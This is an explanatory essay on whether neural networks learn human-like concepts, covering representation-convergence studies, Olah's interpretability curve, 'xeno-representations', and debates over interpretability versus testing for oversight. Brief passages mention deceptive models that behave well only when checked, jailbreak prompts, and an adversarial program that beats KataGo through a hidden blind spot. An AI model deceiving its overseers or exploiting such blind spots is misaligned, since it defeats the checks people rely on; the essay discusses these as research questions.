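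Chan, Lang and Jenner collected mixed evidence. Different image networks often learn to classify examples in a similar order, and researchers can often match up their internal representations. But an early study found features that appeared in only one network. Different training runs of the language model BERT also generalised differently on later tasks, and networks learning a mathematical operation acquired different representations even with the same design and order of training data.

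*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) suggests that interpretable features, meaning ones that make sense to people, arise at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data are diverse enough at that level. This is called the diversity hypothesis. With few examples, a network can score well by using patterns that happen to hold only in those examples. Each new situation rules out some of these shortcuts, leaving patterns that hold generally. The researchers trained networks to play a simple video game on between 100 and 100,000 different game levels, and judged more of the features to be interpretable when the network had trained on more levels.

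Scattering the stars and moons across the canvas in training would have the same effect, because position would stop predicting the shape. But variety in the training data removes only the cues it disrupts. The networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on photographs of many animals still relied on faint patterns. A defender of the convergence view can reply that those photographs vary in their objects but not enough in their fine detail. That may be true, but without an independent measure of diversity at each level, a defender could use the same reply to explain away almost any non-human cue.

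### How researchers compare two representations

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea from single features to whole representations. It proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from pictures and others from text. The paper suggests three reasons. A representation that serves many tasks has to satisfy more constraints, so fewer representations are suitable. Larger networks are more likely to find a good representation if one exists. Training also tends to favour simple solutions among those that fit the data.

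They also analysed an idealised learner that places two observations close together if they occur together more often than chance. Because events in the world determine what occurs together, a learner trained on pictures and one trained on text would learn the same distances. This holds only if each picture and each text captures the event completely, which a short caption rarely does.

To test the hypothesis, researchers must compare networks whose internal activity has different numbers of dimensions and no common axes. They do this by giving both networks the same items and comparing how the items relate to one another within each network. To compare a vision model with a language model, they use captioned pictures, giving the picture to the vision model and the caption to the language model.

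Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap compares two models only by which items are close together in each. For every item, the researcher lists the k items nearest to it in each model, counts how many appear on both lists, and divides by k. The score is the average over all items. With k = 10, a score of 0.3 means an average of three of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is a global measure that uses every pair of items. The researcher makes a table of the similarities between all items in each model, K and L, and centres both tables so that their rows and columns average zero. The score is then

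CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖)

where the numerator multiplies matching entries and adds the products, and the denominator divides out the overall size of each table. A score of 1 means that the two tables are identical apart from scale.

Huh and colleagues found that the overlap in nearest neighbours between vision and language models rose with capability and reached about 0.16. This is far above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance with ten neighbours among 1,024 items, but the models still shared fewer than two neighbours in ten.

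### Correcting for width and depth

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can score as more similar even when their representations are unrelated. One reason is width, the number of dimensions d in a representation. For n items, the CKA of two unrelated representations is roughly proportional to d/n, so it rises as networks get wider. The chance level of neighbour overlap, with k neighbours per item, is k/(n − 1), which does not depend on width.

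Depth has a similar effect. Researchers usually do not know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304. With more comparisons, the highest score tends to be larger by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items of one network, so that its picture of a dog might be paired with the other network's caption for a bridge. They repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers, on many such shuffles, and find the threshold τ that the shuffled scores exceed only about 5% of the time. If the original score s is above τ, the corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise it is zero. An original score of 0.6 becomes 0.56 if the threshold is 0.1, but only 0.2 if it is 0.5.

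The team applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with text and following the procedure of Huh and colleagues. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the researchers saw no systematic increase with model size. The correlation for Procrustes distance, another global measure, fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Video models gave a similar result, although only the two largest showed a clear increase in neighbour overlap.

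The networks became more similar in which items they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place those neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They do not claim to have refuted the Platonic version, since networks with identical distances between items would also have the same neighbours.

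### Ordering the hypotheses by strength

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that studies of convergence reach conflicting results partly because they require different kinds of agreement. They call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of models that meets the first also meets the second.

The Platonic hypothesis is that models converge on the same distances between items, but the main evidence for it is that they agree on which items are neighbours, which is among the weakest criteria for convergence. Agreement on the order of the distances falls between the two. Suppose one model puts a cat and a dog 2 units apart, the dog and a car 5 apart, and the cat and the car 6 apart, while another model has distances of 2, 3 and 4 for the same pairs. The models agree on the order of the distances, and therefore on each item's nearest neighbour, but no change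 of scale turns one set of distances into the other.

Shi and colleagues also dispute the correction. The chance level of CKA depends on how many dimensions a layer effectively uses, and the layer with the highest chance level can largely determine the threshold. As models grow, the threshold may then rise faster than the score. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When the team fixed the layer in advance, in the middle of the network or at the end, the corrected trend kept its original sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The evidence for convergence is therefore weaker than Huh and colleagues supposed, but the correction does not rule it out.

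The agreement about neighbours also has limits. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke et al., 2026) found that it collapses on much larger collections if the number of neighbours compared stays fixed, and concluded that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the models having to agree on much finer distinctions, since ten neighbours are the closest 1% of a thousand items but the closest 0.001% of a million. *Structure over Geometry* (You et al., 2026) reported global convergence in spanning trees, which join all items by the shortest possible set of links. But in the vision and language models that Shi and colleagues studied, about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this result mostly repeats the local one.

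Their mathematical results suggest that the world only partly determines a model's representation. In one idealised model, two learners with different training objectives come to rank all distances in the same order, but the distances themselves never match, however much data the learners receive. In a simple network that compresses and reconstructs its input, the random starting values determine part of the representation's geometry, and more data does not remove their influence. Several predictions from these results failed on trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions, so the results show that such differences can occur, but not that they usually do.

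### From agreement among models to agreement with people

None of these comparisons includes a person. Models might converge on human concepts or on something that people do not use. Different networks already use many of the same patterns in photographs that are too faint for people to see.

Models can also place the same images near each other while using different cues. Suppose every cow in a collection stands on grass and every camel on sand. A model that uses the animals' shapes and a model that uses the ground could both place cows near cows and camels near camels. Neighbour overlap would be high, and only a picture with conflicting cues, such as a cow on sand, would reveal the difference. High overlap therefore cannot replace the conflicting-cue tests that Scimeca and colleagues used.

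Agreement between vision and language models is more impressive than agreement between two vision models, because a language model that reads only captions cannot be responding to pixel patterns. But people wrote those captions and the text from which the language model learned. A commenter on Wentworth's post expects models trained on captioned pictures to learn the concepts of the English language because those concepts help predict the captions. Some of the vision models in the comparison had also learned from human labels or captions, though others had learned from images alone. Training on human text may be a good reason to expect human concepts, but it is a different reason from the structure of the world, and it would not apply to a model trained on tissue slides and survival times.

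Comparing models with people directly avoids this problem. Studies have made this comparison to test whether more accurate vision models see more like people. Such comparisons also raise the question of where human cues come from.

### Cues that people overlook

If people used whichever cues predict best, a model that predicts well would have reason to use the same ones. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) tested that assumption by teaching people and networks to sort unfamiliar figures, made of coloured patches grouped into segments, into five categories. In each version of the task, the figure's overall shape and one other cue predicted its category. The other cue was the colour and location of a single patch, the colour of one segment, the average patch size, or the colour of the whole figure. Twenty-five people took part in each version. The researchers then showed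 new figures with only one of the cues, or with cues that pointed to different categories.

When shape and another cue both predicted the category perfectly, people relied on shape and ignored the patch, the segment and the patch size. Given only one of those three cues, they were right 20 to 24% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers then put the shape cue in only 80% of the training figures and the other cue in all of them. People still relied on shape, and scored 18 to 24% on the other cue alone. The exception was the colour of the whole figure, which 13 of the 25 people relied on when it was as predictive as shape and 18 relied on when it was more predictive.

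The convolutional networks favoured the other cue from the start, and relied on it almost exclusively once it predicted better than shape. Malhotra and colleagues also froze 49 of the 50 layers in a network trained to prefer shape. The network still switched to the other cue when that cue was more predictive.

In a further experiment, people still missed some of these cues when the figures had no consistent shape to distract them. They scored 98.67% with the colour of the whole figure and 52.40% with patch size, but 21.47% with the colour of a segment and 17.47% with the single patch. The networks learned all four cues. In a final experiment, the researchers told people which cue to use, showed them examples, tripled the viewing time to three seconds and offered a larger bonus. People remained at chance on the segment and the patch, although both were plainly visible. The researchers suspect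 limits such as working memory, because a person has to extract several colours from each figure and remember which colour belongs to which category.

The participants may still have preferred shape because, in their lifelong experience, an object's shape usually shows what it is. A rule based on one patch would rarely work outside a laboratory, so someone who believes in convergence can say that people were right to distrust it. But this does not explain why people failed to learn the categories even when they knew which cue mattered and had no other to use. Some human cues probably reflect what people can easily extract and remember, and a network without those limits need not use the same cues.

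A network trained on ordinary objects may also miss what people notice. People are particularly sensitive to how the parts of an object relate to one another. In *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning*, Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues found that convolutional networks learned to classify large sets of objects without acquiring the same sensitivity. This is evidence against one explanation of the human sensitivity, which is that these relations are so useful for telling objects apart that any learner would pick them up.

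## The view that concepts become foreign beyond human level

Models might share human concepts only temporarily, adopting them as they approach human ability and then moving on to better concepts that people don't have. If so, agreement between people and today's models would be poor evidence about whether later models will share human concepts.

The best-known version is a curve that Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, attributed to Olah, one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*. Hubinger warns that the post gives his own interpretation of what Olah believes. The curve relates a model's strength to how easily people can interpret it:

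1. Very simple models are easy to interpret. In a linear regression, anyone can read off how much weight each input has.
2. Somewhat stronger models are hard to interpret. They lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that only roughly track the real thing.
3. Stronger models again have clearer concepts. Hubinger's example is InceptionV1, an image classifier that is easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet.
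4. Around human-level performance the trend reverses, as models turn to "still crisp but now quite alien concepts".

A person looking inside a model beyond human level would find sharply defined features but not know what they represented. Hubinger infers that looking inside models should remain useful up to human-level general AI, though perhaps not far beyond it. He also suspects that the final fall in the curve is an artefact of assuming an unaided human overseer, and that an "amplified" overseer, roughly a person assisted by AI systems, might keep up. The curve measures how well the overseer can understand the model, so it can fall because models advance while the overseer's abilities stay the same.

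Someone who believes in natural abstractions could accept all four stages. Wentworth allows that a mind may lack a natural concept, so a stronger model might find natural concepts that everyone has missed.

### Other explanations for the curve

In a comment on the forum post *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, Olah later explained that he had drawn the curve for a talk in about 2017 as a "vague intuition", and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. He based it on some observations that he calls neither rigorous nor systematic. For recognising handwritten digits, a network with no hidden layer, meaning no stage between the pixels and the answer, is easy to understand, and one with a single hidden layer is very hard. Large convolutional networks are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still. These observations cover the curve's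 dip and rise, but not its final fall.

Olah lists several possible causes and suspects a mixture:

- Weak models cannot express the right concepts, which was the original idea.
- Some networks overfit, meaning that they learn accidents of their training examples, and this makes their features harder to interpret. Harder data sets may reduce the problem.
- Networks can store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. A single neuron may then respond to several unrelated things. Later image models may do less of this.
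- These causes may reinforce one another. An overfitted feature responds only to a few specific cases, and such rare features are the easiest to overlap.
- The pattern may be peculiar to vision, or just to the models he studied.

Only the original idea attributes the dip to the quality of the concepts. Superposition would make single neurons confusing even if all the network's concepts were human, and separating the overlapping features would solve the problem. None of these causes is enough to predict the final fall. That prediction also assumes that better concepts than ours exist for a task and that stronger models will find them.

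Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubts that the curve fits language models. Transformers, the networks behind most of them, are easier to interpret with one layer than with many, whereas tiny image networks are very hard to interpret. The post's author replied that one-layer transformers might belong at the easy start of the curve, with the large models of the time still in the dip. A commenter proposed measuring the total ability that people can explain, since a tiny transformer is easy to understand partly because it does so little. Either reply may be right, but the curve can fit almost any result until somebody specifies where each model lies on it. Even "human level" is not a single point, since GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already surpassed people in some respects.

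*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured part of the curve directly for image networks. It compared nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers picked 84 units at random from each network. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers.

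With photographs as the reference images, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, although most differences between networks were not statistically significant. More accurate networks were no easier to interpret, and they were harder to interpret when the reference images were synthetic ones generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible. All these scores come from an easy version of the task, and they dropped sharply when the two new photographs differed less in how strongly they activated the unit.

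The rise in Olah's curve therefore doesn't seem to continue beyond InceptionV1, at least for single units. AlexNet was not among the nine models, so the study doesn't test the earlier part of the rise. The study also gives little support for the final fall, because a unit that responds to three familiar things may be as hard to predict as one that responds to something unfamiliar.

### Yudkowsky's stronger claim

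Eliezer Yudkowsky of the research institute MIRI expected foreign concepts even in GPT-3, which was still far weaker than people at many tasks, whereas on Olah's curve they arrive only after human level. He writes in the 33rd item of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, that an AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use" and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He distinguishes this from the difficulty of reading a network's numbers, and thinks that even if people could see past the numbers in GPT-3, what lay behind them would be "very likely, incredibly alien".

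He offers no experiment to support this, but the item before it gives a reason. Words record only the surface of human thought, so a model that learns to imitate text has no access to the thinking that produced it. Such a model might predict the next word in a very different way. Like Mądry's point about dogs and cats, this is a good reason not to assume that a model uses human concepts, but it does not show which concepts the model has.

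*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) reports eight team members' views on the list, and this item was among those that divided them most. One agreed "for highly intelligent AI", which is closer to Olah's curve than to Yudkowsky's claim about GPT-3. Another disagreed because the natural abstraction hypothesis seemed likely to be true. Two found it unclear, one because people knew so little about how networks work.

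Researchers have since found many familiar distinctions inside language models. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that identified a direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusing requests. Removing this direction made the model refuse much less often, and adding it made refusals more frequent. Another study found that models represent the days of the week in a circle and use that circle for calendar arithmetic. Taken literally, Yudkowsky's claim is therefore too strong for language models. But the models might also use foreign concepts, a possibility that Pierucci and colleagues examine.

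### Locating a representation without interpreting it

Pierucci and colleagues write M for all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and H for those that people can adequately relate to concepts they have. They call the members of the remainder, X = M \ H, xeno-representations. An internal structure belongs to M only if it reliably tracks some regularity and affects what the model goes on to compute, which excludes arbitrary patterns in the network's activity.

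People easily confuse identifying a representation with interpreting it. Identifying a representation means being able to find it, measure when it is active and change it with predictable effects. Interpreting it means saying which distinction it encodes. Researchers could in principle identify a representation completely and still have no idea what it means.

The definition excludes weaker kinds of strangeness. A mermaid is unfamiliar but made of familiar parts, so anyone can grasp it. Lacking a word for something isn't enough either. Russian has separate everyday words for lighter and darker blue, but English speakers can see the difference. The definition is less clear about what makes a human concept "adequate", or whether X contains concepts that people merely lack or ones they could never acquire. Pierucci and colleagues say they are claiming more than that there are ideas people can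 understand but wouldn't have thought of, yet they also hope that researchers will eventually translate some xeno-representations.

This ambiguity affects how worrying the view is. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, also start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, but treat the difference as a communication problem that new words could solve. As a demonstration, they introduced one new word for controlling the length of a language model's answers and another for making them more varied. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess without human games, developed strategies unfamiliar to experts. Strong players have since learned some of its concepts. If X contains only concepts like these, it will shrink as people learn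 them.

### Why searches find familiar concepts

Nearly everything researchers have found inside language models is familiar. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that a vast universe has shown no sign of other civilisations. They answer that researchers search mainly for familiar things. For example, a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activity, needs examples that people have already labelled. Other methods compare units with a fixed list of visual concepts, or begin with a written description of a personality trait.

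Some methods start without labels. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a network that learns to reconstruct another network's activity from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers then usually judge the features by whether a person or another language model can describe them sensibly, so this step again favors familiar concepts.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) shows that a sensible description of a feature can prove little. The researchers applied sparse autoencoders to language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and to untrained copies with random parameters. A language model described each feature, and the researchers scored each description by how well the model could use it to pick out the words that activated the feature. In many settings, the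 random copies scored about as well as the trained models, especially at the larger sizes. A control that replaced each word's input with fresh noise scored near chance.

Heap and colleagues suspect that random networks preserve or even amplify structure already present in the text, but they leave the cause to later work. Features from random copies tended to respond to one word or a few, whereas those in the later layers of trained models responded to more varied words. The scores don't reflect this difference, so high average scores can't establish that a model computes with human concepts.

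A feature without a description isn't necessarily foreign either. Many features in sparse autoencoders are active so often that researchers suspected they were artefacts of the method. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun and Stolfo (2025) found that many of them have specific functions, such as tracking a word's position in the text, marking its part of speech, or regulating how widely the model spreads probability across possible next words. Some of these functions are not everyday concepts, but anyone can understand them once a researcher has worked them out.

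The search-bias argument thus weakens the evidence that models use only human concepts, without providing evidence that they use others.

### Counting the possible distinctions

Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that a network has room for more distinctions than people can describe:

1. The state of a network at one point in its computation is a list of numbers, z = (z₁, …, z_m). Let Z be the set of all possible states.
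2. A property of the state is any subset P ⊆ Z. "The refusal direction exceeds a threshold", for example, picks out one such subset.
3. Every description is a finite string of symbols from a finite or countable alphabet. All such strings can go into a single numbered list, so at most countably many properties have a description.
4. If the numbers can take any real value, Z is infinite. By Cantor's theorem, the subsets of an infinite set are too numerous for any numbered list.
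5. Some properties therefore have no description.

The mathematics is correct, but Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion does not strictly apply to real networks. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so Z has a finite number N of states and 2^N properties. Anyone with enough time could describe each property by listing its states. The remaining difference is between properties that have short descriptions and properties that have only extremely long ones.

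This gap is large even in tiny systems. Ten units that are each on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ properties. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions are shorter than 1,000 binary digits, so at most one property in 2²⁴, or about 17 million, has such a description. The same is true of ten light switches or ten neurons in a human brain, so the gap can't show that networks have concepts that people lack.

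Another problem with the counting argument is that nearly all these subsets are arbitrary collections of states that no network distinguishes. A trained network's parameter file and the program that runs it together form a finite description of everything the network computes, so every distinction the network makes has an exact description, though it may be long.

Such a description may not help anyone understand the distinction, even if it is short, as with the classifier that adds 10,000 faint cues. The difficulty is finding a description that people can use, and counting strings of symbols doesn't show whether they can find one.

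Pierucci and colleagues say that whether trained models contain xeno-representations is an empirical question. They cite theorems showing that neural networks can approximate very broad classes of functions, and note that none of these theorems requires the functions to make sense to people. A network's design therefore allows foreign concepts, but whether the network acquires any depends on its training.

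### Strength or distance from human data

Pierucci and colleagues expect substantial overlap between models and people because language models learn mostly from human writing. They see more room for foreign concepts when AI agents train together on a shared task, because each agent then benefits from whatever helps its partners, even if people can't follow it. Some earlier experiments fit this view. Agents that invented their own signals got near-perfect results using codes that people could hardly interpret. Others started with human language but drifted away from it once training rewarded only success at the task. In another experiment, the signals that agents developed also changed how they represented what they saw.

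These experiments used agents far below human level, so strength may be the wrong horizontal axis for Olah's curve. The training signal's distance from human data could matter more. A very capable model trained on human text might keep mostly human concepts, while a weak model trained only with other machines might not. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary strength and training independently.

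### Evidence for and against

A convincing xeno-representation would have to pass several tests, most of which Pierucci and colleagues propose. It should reappear on new inputs, and independent methods should find a related structure. Changing it should alter the model's behaviour in a specific way, and more than random changes of the same size do. Researchers should confirm this effect on data they did not use to find the representation. Human descriptions of it should remain poor or keep changing while the structure itself stays stable.

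The last test needs a way to tell when a description is poor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) offers a measure that would suit, which is how much more often people correctly predict a model's behaviour in new cases with an explanation than without one. It also measures whether different people interpret the same explanation the same way. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, an unexpected turn in a piece of music, and an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule. "An expectation that is later revised" roughly describes all three. If people given that phrase could predict the feature's response to new examples, the phrase would be adequate. If they could not, even after experts had refined the phrase and people had practised on many examples, the feature would be a serious candidate for a foreign concept.

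To support Olah's curve, the evidence would also have to show a trend. Among similarly trained models, features that pass these tests should account for more of a model's behaviour once it surpasses people in a field. Those features should also be sharply defined, because confused ones would suggest that the model was still in the curve's dip.

Evidence against the view would accumulate more gradually. Researchers might keep finding good descriptions for candidate foreign concepts, as they did for the frequently active features, or better methods might steadily reduce the unexplained part of the same model. An unexplained remainder wouldn't prove the view, since the tools themselves can produce puzzling features. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments on artificial languages in which sparse autoencoders found features that matched readable properties of the input but had little effect on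 what the model computed.

They report no candidate that passes the tests. Their catalogue of xeno-representations is hypothetical. Its first entry, the "echoid", makes distant words more likely to share a spelling feature. They say people could describe this regularity completely, so by their own definition it belongs in H.

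## Whether oversight requires understanding the cues

Some writers hold that people should rely on a model only if overseers can follow the reasons behind its answers. Others hold that thorough testing is enough, as it often is for a drug, even if nobody can interpret the model's cues. Neither side insists that models use human cues, but the disagreement matters more when they don't, because reasons based on non-human cues are the hardest to follow.

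### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment call for interpretable models. She means models restricted in form so that people in the field can follow how the inputs lead to the answer. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret.

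Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether somebody will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 pieces of information. From data on Broward County, Florida, a program called CORELS produced this alternative:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
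- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that the two make correct and incorrect predictions at similar rates on the Florida data. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if doing so lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Problems of this kind can take extremely long to solve, but CORELS found the best list for these data in under a minute.

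A judge who can read a model's rules can see what they leave out. COMPAS doesn't use the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Long questionnaires are also prone to typing errors. If each of 130 answers has an independent 1% chance of containing an error, about 73% of questionnaires (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one.

Many developers keep the black box and fit a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin objects that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. The explanation may also use different cues from the black box. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a model that included race, then claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the approximation could predict the scores accurately even if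 COMPAS never used race directly.

Rudin rejects the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate, at least where the inputs are already meaningful quantities such as age. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Her team gained more by reading the results to find faults in the data and correcting them.

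Her case is strong for tables of meaningful variables and weaker for photographs and tissue scans, where she accepts that interpretability is much harder to define. She thinks an interpretable model might also find any hidden pattern important enough to help a black box. The tumour cells beside fat fit this view, since pathologists learned to score them, but the classifier that adds up 10,000 faint cues does not, because no short list of rules could match it. Concept bottleneck models, which force a network to base its answers on named human concepts, are one attempt to extend her approach to images.

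Rudin considers two possible laws. One would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The other, weaker law would make organisations that introduce black boxes report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Even people who think testing is enough could accept the weaker law, since it only requires another test.

### Inspecting a model before release

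Olah would allow complicated models and have people examine them. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he thinks of an audit before deployment as a "mulligan", or free second attempt. If the audit shows the model has learned a wrong rule, its developers discard the model and train another. Such an audit could have caught the horse classifier's reliance on the source tag before anyone used the classifier.

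His long-term aim resembles turning a compiled program back into code that people can read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the model. To measure progress, his team used an "auditing game". One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels pictures of dogs and cats together as rifles. Another must work out what changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. The post limits the claim to models that are not actively trying to deceive those tools.

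In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who leads the AI company Anthropic, applies similar reasoning to language models. He argues that developers who don't understand a model's mechanisms struggle to rule out harmful behaviour. They can discover a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets round the model's restrictions, only by trying prompts until one works. Deception is even harder to test for, because a deceptive model may behave well whenever somebody checks. He compares asking such a model about itself to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is unreliable.

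Anthropic's stated goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei nevertheless opposed making such inspections compulsory because the methods were too immature for a law to specify what companies should do. He reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Anthropic also hopes to profit from interpretability, but that does not weaken the argument about deception.

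An auditor of this kind doesn't need the model to use human cues, but must be able to recognise a dangerous rule. If the model used a foreign concept of the kind Pierucci and colleagues describe, the auditor could not tell whether it was harmful.

### The argument from medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence from experience and trials that the drugs helped was enough for doctors to use them.

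Treatments based on convincing explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer returning. Clinical trials eventually showed this was false. Researchers also ended a trial of high-dose beta-carotene and retinol early because participants taking them developed more cancer and died more often than the control group.

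People who draw on this history want regulators to treat a model like a drug, approving it for a specific task after tests on data from several settings and trials against current care, and discouraging other uses. Some go further and call a general preference for simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that an accurate prediction helps a patient only if a clinician understands it well enough to act on it properly, so comparing accuracy alone can favour the wrong system.

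Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, base the case for testing on a philosophical view they call computational reliabilism. In their view, doctors can be justified in believing a result if the algorithm that produced it is reliable, even if nobody can follow its steps. The evidence of reliability comes from outside the algorithm.

They also argue that transparency only moves the problem. Suppose A is a black box that classifies skin cancers, and P is a program that explains A's answers by the size, shape and colour of a mole. A doctor needs some reason to believe that P describes A correctly, and if P is opaque too, the doctor is no better off.

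Rudin could accept all of this, because her rule list needs no P. The argument also conflicts with reliabilism itself. If a good record can justify trust in A even when nobody can follow A, it can justify trust in P too. Researchers can test P's explanations, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse pictures. Durán and Jongsma have therefore shown only that explanations need testing, not that they cannot help.

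In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether there is a black box problem. She argues that "interpretable" and similar words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so they do little to solve the problems behind the demand for interpretability. Someone worried about discrimination, for instance, could test for it directly. Rudin agrees that no single definition fits every field, but she thinks each field can define the term for its own purposes. The CORELS list, which anyone can apply by hand, shows that this is possible at least sometimes.

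Durán and Jongsma accept that reliable knowledge doesn't settle what a doctor should do. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that an algorithm that recommends chemotherapy may contain a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth. If neither doctor nor patient can see that judgement, they can't question it, and measuring the algorithm's accuracy won't show whether the patient would have chosen differently.

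### How far a test result extends

Suppose a hospital tests a model on n patients and finds no serious errors. If the model makes such errors at a rate p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 patients without a serious error, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in 1,000. The calculation assumes that future patients resemble those tested.

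Véliz and colleagues imagine how this assumption could fail. Because of a toxic factory, patients from one postal district tend to have more serious cancers, and a model learns this association. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the model still rates doubtful scans from that district as serious. Some patients have unnecessary operations as a result. Nobody notices, because once a surgeon has removed a tumour, it is hard to tell that it would have been harmless. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would expose the mistake.

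An overseer who knew that the model used the postal district would have had a reason to retest it when the factory closed. People who know a model's cues can therefore recognize when an old test result no longer applies. Without that knowledge they have to keep retesting, which works well when outcomes arrive quickly but not when they take years. The comparison with aspirin is also imperfect, as Véliz and colleagues point out, because aspirin's mechanism stays constant while many algorithms change as they receive new data.

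A model can predict accurately and still be unsafe for deciding treatment, as a case from pneumonia care shows. A neural network predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients. This matched the data, because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. If a hospital had used the scores to decide who needed intensive care, it might have sent these patients home. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

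Supporters of testing reply that the network correctly predicted deaths under existing care, and that nobody had validated it for deciding who should receive care. This defence is fair, but a hospital could easily have overlooked the difference between the two tasks. The strange role of asthma made that difference obvious. A trial would also have revealed the problem, but it might have harmed patients.

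### A weak player that beats KataGo

Tests on ordinary cases are even less informative when someone is searching for failures. The clearest demonstration comes from Go, a board game in which players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and plays far better than any person.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but had no access to its parameters. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

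The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting of 4,096 search steps per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps per move, which would take over an hour on a powerful home computer. Yet amateurs beat the attacker easily, because it was not good at Go in general. It won by drawing KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until just before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help.

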